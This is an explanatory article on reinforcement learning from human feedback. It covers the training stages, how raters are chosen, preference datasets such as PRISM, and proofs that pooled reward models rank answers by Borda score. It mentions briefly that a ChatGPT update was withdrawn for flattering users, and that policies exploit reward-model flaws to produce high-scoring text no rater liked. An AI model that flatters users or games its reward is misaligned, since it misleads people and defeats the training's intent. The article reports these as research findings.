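# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: averaged preferences and individual users

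## How an assistant is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI assistant on people's judgments of its answers. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI named it as the training method behind ChatGPT, and most leading assistants have since used some form of it. Standard RLHF pools everyone's picks into one score. But people want different things from an assistant, and one person wants different things on different days, so it matters how training handles their disagreements.

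### Why developers learn the reward from people

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever brought higher rewards. Sometimes the reward is easy to define. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target.

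There is no such formula for conversation. In another of Lambert's examples, someone writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A blunt answer might tell them that they'll be fine and should practise their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warm one might acknowledge that the situation is stressful, suggest one quick run-through and a choice of one or two points for the audience to remember, and give the person permission to rest. The practical advice is nearly the same in both. A rule that rewarded sympathy would favour the warm answer, but it would also favour sympathy where it isn't needed, such as in a reply about train times. Rewarding brevity would favour the blunt answer, but also many short answers that are useless.

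In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of specifying what makes an answer good to tacit knowledge. They argue that people weigh considerations they could hardly state, let alone formalise, but are much better at recognising a good answer. Lambert makes the related practical point that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore collect people's judgments of answers and train a model to infer the rule behind them.

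Comparing two answers is easy because the person does not have to explain the choice or rate either answer on a scale. But the developer learns only which answer the person preferred, and both may be poor.

### The stages

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict what comes next from a very large amount of text. A base model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer it. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produced the right name and then continued with executive orders and calendar trivia. Given the message about the presentation, a base model might continue the message instead of replying.

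**Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to answer requests. Developers collect example requests with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers piece by piece. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical, was trained on roughly ten thousand examples at this stage. The model now replies to the panicking speaker, sometimes bluntly and sometimes warmly, because its words are picked partly at random. An assistant viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a *policy*. The model at this point, before any preference training, is the *reference model*, and developers keep an unchanged copy of it for later.

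The next step is **collecting pairwise comparisons**. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person who judges answers to produce training data, picks one. The resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT.

Developers use the records to **fit a reward model**, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. They usually build it from the fine-tuned model and train it to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. They normally use the Bradley–Terry assumption that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose the higher-scoring answer. If most raters chose warmth for the panicking speaker, the warm answer gets the higher score.

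Developers train a substitute for human judges mostly to save money. Lambert puts the price of one human judgment at about a dollar or more, and reinforcement learning needs scores for a great many new answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook for newcomers to the field, gives the same reason, and explains a high reward as a sign that most people think the response is good. That explanation is accurate enough, but it reflects a decision to score responses by majority opinion, which the person using the assistant may not share.

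According to Halpern and colleagues, the substitute must also generalize from the answers that raters judged to new answers, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to all users. Errors in the last of these are hard to detect during training, because the developer can check only the raters' opinions.

**Reinforcement learning** then changes the assistant itself. The policy produces answers to a new set of prompts, about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The whole answer counts as one action and receives one score, whereas in the usual setting of reinforcement learning each action changes the situation for the next. Over many rounds, the policy's answers to anxious speakers become warmer, because warm answers scored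 well.

The reward model is an approximation based on a limited set of answers, so the policy can drift into text that scores highly but that no rater would have liked, such as five sentences of sympathy with no advice. To limit this drift, developers subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and grows as the policy's distribution over answers moves away from the reference model's. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves less room to increase the reward.

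Since 2023 many developers have skipped the separate reward model. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. Lambert explains that it solves the same optimisation problem with fewer components, so it pools the raters' choices just as the longer procedure does. Both methods produce a single policy, so everyone who sends the message about the presentation gets an answer drawn from the same distribution.

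### History

The method predates chatbots, and Lambert's main reference for it is a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They had people compare short clips of a program learning to play Atari games, then trained the program on a reward inferred from those choices. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models and settled much of the vocabulary, including reward models and the KL term. Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarising text in 2020. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT follow instructions in general, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used it to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but collecting the data slightly differently. Researchers can check a learned reward against the score in an Atari game, but a conversation with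 a nervous speaker has no comparable measure.

### The method's place in 2026

RLHF no longer dominates post-training, the training done after the base model is built. Lambert now calls it "just one piece of post-training", and the other pieces have grown quickly.

The main alternative to a learned reward model is a reward that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends these rewards wherever a task allows. They cost almost nothing to run, always give the same result, and have fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned reward model does. But according to the guide, they mostly can't measure open-ended helpfulness. For example, no program can check whether someone who was panicking needed a blunt answer or a warm one.

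For such cases, developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Lambert puts the cost of an AI judgment at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as noisy with little bias, and AI data as consistent but with biases that systematically affect the trained model. In a related technique, a language model scores an answer against a rubric of explicit criteria, and the scores are combined into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics alongside human feedback and checkable rewards as a kind of reward in current use.

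Some of the standards come from written specifications of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices replace those of a human rater.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe combining human feedback with other training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew because it flattered users, describes fine-tuning on ideal answers followed by reinforcement learning on several signals. These include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists both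 human and AI feedback among its training techniques. Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 emphasises the constitution, which states the values that post-training aims for, but still reports that crowd workers help to improve the models through "preference selection".

None of these documents gives the weight of each training signal, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. People outside the companies therefore can't tell how much of an assistant's manner comes from pooled human comparisons. Those comparisons probably have the most influence where the other signals offer the least guidance. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These include tone, length and how much comfort to give, and reasonable people differ on them.

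The difficulty remains when a document replaces the raters. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is also made by combining people's preferences, in this case about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when two principles conflict. Suppose one principle is to be candid and another is to be kind. An AI judge that applies both to the message about the presentation will still choose an answer, and training will apply that choice to every user.

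### Raters and users

A *user* is a person who uses the finished assistant, and may or may not resemble the raters. Anthropic engages its crowd workers through data work platforms. Lambert describes the detailed instructions, covering priorities and corner cases, that a developer and its data supplier agree on before such work begins. A rater who reads the message about the presentation isn't the person who has to give it. The rater uses someone else's guidelines to judge what a worried stranger should receive, then moves on to the next pair.

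The two groups overlap. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumb up or down, and Anthropic trains on data from users who have agreed to it. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists information from users alongside information from human trainers and researchers. But most users neither volunteer their data nor rate answers, and they might not have answered the same way as those who do.

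Whether this matters depends on why raters disagree. The standard method, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one correct answer. That is reasonable for many prompts. If two raters disagree about the capital of France, one of them is wrong, and more raters will outvote the mistake. But a rater who prefers the blunt answer for the panicking speaker may not have made a mistake.

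### What a pooled comparison drops

If 100 raters compare the two answers, and 60 choose the warm one and 40 the blunt one, the reward model trains on 100 records of the same three-part form and learns to score warmth moderately higher.

The reward model does not learn which raters chose which answer. The 40 who preferred the less warm answer might be scattered at random among the raters, or they might include nearly everyone over fifty, or nearly everyone from one country. The records and the scores would look the same in each case. A user who would have sided with the 40 gets the same assistant as everyone else, one that leans toward warmth.

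The reward model also isn't trained on how strongly the raters felt. The 60 who preferred the warm answer may hardly have cared, while the other 40 may have found it condescending. Some developers do collect this information. Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which let raters mark one answer as slightly or greatly better. The researchers then reduced those ratings to a plain choice before training the reward model. The model turns the remaining 60–40 split into a gap between two scores. A wide gap can therefore mean that nearly everyone had a faint preference, and a minority's strong objection can be hidden behind a narrow one.

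The record also leaves out the circumstances of the choice. The same speaker might welcome sympathy the evening before the talk and want two brisk lines ten minutes before it. The reward model could have taken the time into account if the message had mentioned it, because the prompt is part of the model's input. When the message leaves it out, each rater has to imagine a situation, and the record does not show which one. Lambert observes that a rater's preferences can also shift while labeling many examples in a row, but the training treats every judgment as independent of the last.

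## Choosing raters and collecting comparisons

A team collecting comparisons decides who will rate, whose prompts the raters will see, what the instructions say, which answers appear side by side, and what form the judgments take. These decisions limit what a model can learn about differences between people, because training can't recover differences that are missing from the data.

How to choose raters and collect comparisons depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the assistant should behave.

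Who should compare the warm and blunt answers to the panicking speaker depends on the raters' role. If the raters stand in for the designers, the team should hire people who reproduce its own judgments, check them against examples it has labelled itself, and overrule them when they get one wrong. If the question is whether the advice would calm someone down, the team should hire people who know about anxiety. If the raters have authority, they must be a random or representative sample, and the team has reason to follow their verdict even where it disagrees.

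Many teams measure quality by how often raters agree. Coyne argues that this makes sense when raters are copying the designers' judgments or reporting facts, but not when they represent a divided public. Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into parts and choosing a role for the raters in each. A team could then ask experts whether a model's advice is sound and ask a public sample how much sympathy the response should express.

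### The InstructGPT raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and a score of six out of seven for the written replies. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about.

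Only 19 raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree.

Customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website supplied about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model, and the raters wrote the rest. More than 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, customers joined from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group toward the company's own networks. Using customers' prompts kept the data close to what people were asking for. But the raters didn't know what an answer would be used for, so they had to infer what the customer wanted, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. Different people might have interpreted some of the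 skipped prompts differently.

When collecting the comparisons used to train the reward model, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluations of the assistant because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness.

Instructions can also have unintended effects, and a reward model can't distinguish raters' own preferences from those their employer told them to apply. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible.

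The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random between two answers. The screening test does not appear to have produced this agreement by removing people with other tastes, because a second group of raters, who came from the same suppliers but took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models on four fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 72.4% for the raters used in training and slightly lower, at 69.6%, for the others.

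These results are reassuring about other contractors from the same suppliers, but they are much weaker evidence about users, who were never asked. To save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, so for most prompts we cannot know whether another contractor would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to their raters, to themselves as writers of the instructions, and to the customers who sent the prompts. They did not claim that any of these was the right source of preferences.

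### Rater pools in 2025 and 2026

Commercial developers have since disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers mostly explained how they collected judgments, but gave limited detail on how they selected and trained raters or how the raters' backgrounds might have influenced the data. Chalkidis found recent documents especially lacking in information about human feedback.

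Research teams tend to describe their rater pools more fully, although their raters may not resemble those who train commercial assistants. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports on 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, who judged which action was preferable in a described situation. The data was for testing models, not for preference training. Support for actions that showed a given trait was similar across the demographic groups recorded.

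This is some evidence that a more varied pool doesn't always change the result, but weaker evidence that people agree. If every age group splits 60–40 between a warm answer and a blunt one, the groups look identical, but two people picked at random still disagree almost half the time.

### How far preferences vary: PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues looked for the variation that a small, screened pool of raters would miss. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The sample included two groups chosen to match the British and American populations by age, ethnicity and gender.

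Participants first completed a survey about themselves and about how an AI should behave. They then talked to language models from a pool of 21 on topics they chose. The researchers asked for two conversations about anything, two about something connected with the participant's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100. The participant then continued with the model they had rated highest. Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good. The study produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to the rater's profile.

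People of different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Participants still preferred different answers across such clusters, so differences in topic did not fully explain their disagreement.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. The ranking also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr, an open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the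 opposite.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American data, samples of only men chose worse for the population than mixed samples of the same size. Samples of 100 white participants chose well for the population on average, but left non-white participants worse off.

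No single model would have given most people the answer they preferred. The most popular one among the American participants was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, though that is well above the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM probably overstates how much people disagree in everyday use, because it deliberately steered participants toward controversy. Some of the variation also comes from individuals using the slider inconsistently. But the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and a broader sample might have disagreed more.

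### Answers too alike to separate people

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can only choose among the answers it is shown, and these can be too similar when they all come from one model. This happened in PRISM after the opening message, when one model wrote both answers. These answers were more alike in style and content than the answers to the opening message, and their ratings were closer together.

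*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model rarely produces the religious reply, raters who would have preferred it have to choose between two secular ones, and their recorded choices look like everyone else's.

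To find out how common this is, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three were hand-picked to express different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B. The values came from two dimensions on which respondents to the World Values Survey differ most. One runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions.

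The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. The English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis left out every case where someone picked the ordinary Llama answer, so this figure doesn't measure how many people were content with a model's default answer. The evidence that the models' answers lacked variety is clearer. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. More randomness in the wording did not reliably increase this variety.

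As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. Answers written separately each tend to follow the model's default, but when the model writes them together, later answers can depart from earlier ones. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer rose to 53%, although the prompt named neither value.

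They also tested whether this affects training. For the PRISM prompts, they prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent draws from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one Llama model asked for variety. A GPT-4o judge chose the answer in each pair that better expressed a given value, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on those choices. They then compared how well each model expressed the value with how well the same model did before fine-tuning. Models trained on either of the first two sets did little better than chance, while those trained on negatively correlated answers won about 70–90% of the time.

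The same AI judge made the choices used for training and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model a value when the candidate responses differ on it, but it doesn't show whether any users would be better served.

The team used the technique to build a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Each rater chose among four answers. At the start of a conversation, these were three varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how opinion divides on one question. By comparison, Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 has 115 raters, with one per prompt, and doesn't link judgments to the people who made them. The median rater in Community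 Alignment completed 26 conversations, against six in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn one person's tastes and allows methods that need several comparisons from each rater.

Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons among near-duplicate answers carry little information, and that the number of copies can change the scores the reward model learns. An answer might then score higher or lower merely because the language model happened to phrase it in many ways. However, candidates chosen to differ in values will probably provoke more disagreement than the replies people ordinarily receive, so the size of the split isn't a reliable measure of everyday dissatisfaction.

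### The form of the judgment

Raters can express the same opinion in several ways, and the choice is largely between ease and detail.

| Form | What the developer learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which one the rater prefers | No strength, reason or alternative |
| Ranking of several answers | The order of all of them | Still no strength, and the resulting pairs overlap |
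| Rating on a scale | How good each answer seemed, including when all are poor | More effort, and people use scales differently |
| Written critique | Reasons, and what was missing | Slow to write, and needs interpreting before training |
| Thumb up or down | Whether a user liked the answer they got | No rival answer, and most users don't respond |

InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, far more comparisons than a single choice. When the researchers shuffled these pairs together as separate judgments, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. They also encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as ties, and dropped the ties before training.

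Kirk and colleagues chose a slider because ratings can be turned into a ranking, but not the reverse. A slider also records how strong a preference is. They concede that it takes more thought and that scores are harder to compare between people, since one participant may give a 70 where another would give a 90.

Written comments can add information that numbers don't capture. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. One liked an answer because it gave measured advice and recognised that children develop at their own pace. PRISM asked participants to comment on the whole conversation, including what an ideal one would have looked like, so they could describe an answer that no model offered. For example, someone preparing a talk might want three likely questions to rehearse rather than comfort or tips, and they can't ask for those questions by choosing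 between the warm and blunt answers.

With any of these forms, whether raters speak for themselves depends on the wording of the question. Coyne contrasts asking whether most people would find an answer offensive, which calls for a report on others' views, with asking whether the system should be unable to produce it, which calls for a decision. A rater who likes the blunt answer might still choose the warm one because they think most people need it. If other raters choose what they like, the dataset mixes forecasts of public opinion with personal tastes, and the records don't distinguish between them.

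### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM's survey included an open question about how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of replies, and no other value reached 25%. The replies averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and someone who did not mention politeness may still want it. Sorting the replies also took some interpretation, and two human coders reached only moderate agreement.

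People meant different things by even the most popular request. Some wanted facts from recognised experts, some wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and others wanted the truth however unpopular. These wishes can conflict. For example, an answer that reports the scientific consensus on a disputed subject could satisfy the first group but seem like censorship to the last.

People wanted opposite things on other matters. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and 57% of this group were in favour, 33% were against and the rest were mixed. Some asked for warmth and emotional support, while others found a humanlike machine creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. About 11% mentioned guardrails, meaning restrictions on what the AI will produce, and 65% of this group wanted them while 23% objected.

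Many replies were conditional. People asked for one behaviour by default and another on request, or for different behaviour in professional work and in storytelling. One wrote that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A choice between two answers to one prompt records at most what that person wanted in that case, not when they would want something different.

People's choices can also conflict with what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the participant had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but raters who don't notice an error may reward it, even if they would rank truthfulness first.

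## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

After collecting comparisons, a developer turns them into scores. Almost any sensible method will rank the answers the same way if the raters agree, but if they disagree, the method works as a voting rule. The standard method ranks answers much as an election rule called the Borda count does.

### The formula and the loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives the probability that a rater who sees answers a and b to a prompt x will pick a:

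P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here r(x, a) is the reward model's score for answer a, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

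To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores match the recorded choices:

L(θ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

The sum Σ runs over all the records. In each one, y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. θ stands for the reward model's adjustable numbers, which determine r, and log is the natural logarithm. A record adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred answer scores two points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores two points lower. Minimising the total loss is the same as choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

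Of the 100 raters who compared the answers to the panicking speaker, 60 chose the warm answer and 40 chose the blunt one. If g is the warm answer's lead in score, the loss is 60 log(1 + exp(−g)) + 40 log(1 + exp(g)). It is smallest at g = log(60/40), or about 0.41, where the formula predicts a 60–40 split. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 60 records but increase it by more on the other 40. If all 100 raters had chosen the warm answer, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew and no value of g would minimize it, so theoretical work usually adds a small penalty on large scores.

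The method works well for one person. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that if a single rater's choices follow the formula, the fitted scores approach that rater's values as comparisons accumulate. Problems arise when developers fit one set of scores to many people.

### The college-grant example

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the effects of *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. A rater's identity is hidden context when a developer pools everyone's records anonymously. Other examples are a momentary lapse of attention and the day of the week, if it affects what people like. Raters' instructions can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's public dataset, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness,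 but the input to a reward model trained on both sets of judgements doesn't indicate which standard a rater applied.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful and whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would prefer other content. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need the money.

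Suppose, for example, that 80% of users have higher incomes and that users value the two possible answers as follows.

| Users | Share | Answer without the grant | Answer with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.48 | 0.60 |

*Average utility* is the mean, over all users, of how much each one values an answer. It is higher when the answer includes the grant, because the lower-income students gain ten times as much from it as the others lose. But if each user picks the answer they value more, 80% of the choices are for the answer without the grant. The fitted scores then put that answer ahead by log(80/20) = log 4, or about 1.39. This gap has the opposite sign from the difference in average utility. Its size depends only on how many people are on each side, so it would be the same if the lower-income students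 valued the grant a hundred times as much.

Including the missing context, here family income, in the prompt would help. More data from the same customers would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

The example also depends on people choosing consistently. Suppose instead that each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between the values they place on the two answers multiplied by β, the *choice sharpness*, which measures how reliably they pick the answer they value more. When β is 1, the higher-income students, who hardly care, choose the answer without the grant only 52% of the time, while the lower-income students choose the one with it 73% of the time. Overall, 53% of the choices favour the grant, and the fitted scores rank the two answers correctly. Once β passes about 5, the higher-income majority chooses the answer without the grant often enough for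 it to score higher. Choices therefore reveal something about the strength of people's preferences only if people choose less consistently when they care less.

### Ranking by Borda score

With only two answers, the fitted scores follow the majority, but with more, they rank answers by *Borda score*, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

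The proof relies on the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating the loss with respect to the score of an answer y, and setting the result to zero, gives this condition:

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y over z)

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y, and the right-hand side is y's Borda score, which is its average win rate in the data. Training therefore makes the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular other answer.

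If we also compare each answer with itself and count that as a tie, the total on each side rises by one half. The left-hand side for an answer y is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z and is the same function for every y. Since f increases with t, one answer has a higher score r than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The small penalty on large scores adds another increasing term, so it doesn't affect the argument.

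According to Halpern and colleagues, the condition goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and several researchers, including Bradley and Terry, later found it independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and hidden context.

Suppose that 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
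|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

B gets the highest reward, although equal majorities of raters prefer A to B and A to C. Solving the condition above, with A's score set to 0, gives B about 0.53 and C about −0.99. These scores imply that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, because every rater prefers B to C, which would require an infinite gap between their scores. The loss is smallest when, for each answer, the errors in its predicted win rates against the other two cancel out.

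B may be the right winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, so it tends to pick compromises and mark down answers that divide people. They also give the classic criticism that bland answers can beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. For an assistant, this would mean that a competent, inoffensive reply to the panicking speaker beats both a very warm one and a very blunt one, even if most people would have liked one of those better.

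When several raters judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice, and this small change in data processing can reverse the outcome. A's 55–45 wins over both rivals then count as unanimous, so the fitted scores put A first. Halpern and colleagues note that this step replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

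Fitted scores can also put answers in the wrong order when the majority favours the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. In an example constructed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value one answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A second answer is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. The first answer beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but the second beats the third with 90%. That gives the second answer a Borda score of 0.65, ahead of 0.60 for the first, although its average utility is less than half as high.

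Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by rewriting the Borda score as an average of percentiles, where each percentile is how highly one person ranks an answer among all the answers that person might have seen. Someone's favourite answer gets the same top percentile whether they slightly prefer it or badly need it, so strong preferences lose much of their weight. That was harmful in the grant example, but they warn that giving in to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport what they like.

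### When the averaging is harmless

Despite these examples, pooling often gives the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the fitted scores to rank answers by average utility. Each person's utility for an answer can be written as the average utility plus a personal deviation. The deviations must be independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Two deviations must also have some chance of differing only slightly, so that even a small lead in average utility changes some choices.

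Suppose answer a has a higher average utility than answer b. Since the deviations follow the same distribution, a beats any third answer at least as often as b does. It also beats b more than half the time, so a has a higher Borda score than b.

The condition is plausible when people disagree because they are tired or have misread something. If such errors affect the warm and blunt answers equally, they cancel out over many raters. The errors don't have to be small, since errors that follow a normal or uniform distribution meet the condition.

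The grant example breaks the condition in two ways. For the answer with the grant, the deviations are −0.1 for the higher-income students and +0.4 for the others. For the answer without it, they are +0.12 and −0.48. The distributions differ, and the deviations aren't independent, because students who gain from one answer lose from the other. Lasting differences in taste or circumstances will often produce this pattern. For example, a reply to a grieving user that draws on religious faith probably divides people more than a secular one. The order may still be correct in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

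### Why average utility can't always be recovered

A better way of fitting the scores can't fully solve the problem, because pooled comparisons sometimes lack the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations, described here using the warm and blunt answers. Everyone in both populations values the blunt answer at 0. In the first, half the people value the warm answer at 3 and half at −1, so its average utility is 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average utility is −1.

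In both populations, half the people choose the warm answer and half choose the blunt one, so the records are identical however many a developer collects. Any method that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore rank the answers the same way for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them. The theorem covers every such method, not only those based on the Bradley–Terry formula.

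In this proof, people always choose the answer they value more. When a person's choices vary, they give some information about how strongly that person prefers one answer, as the grant example showed. But Procaccia and colleagues prove that this information isn't enough to estimate average values reliably. Even with two raters and two answers, and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the estimates can be wrong by any amount.

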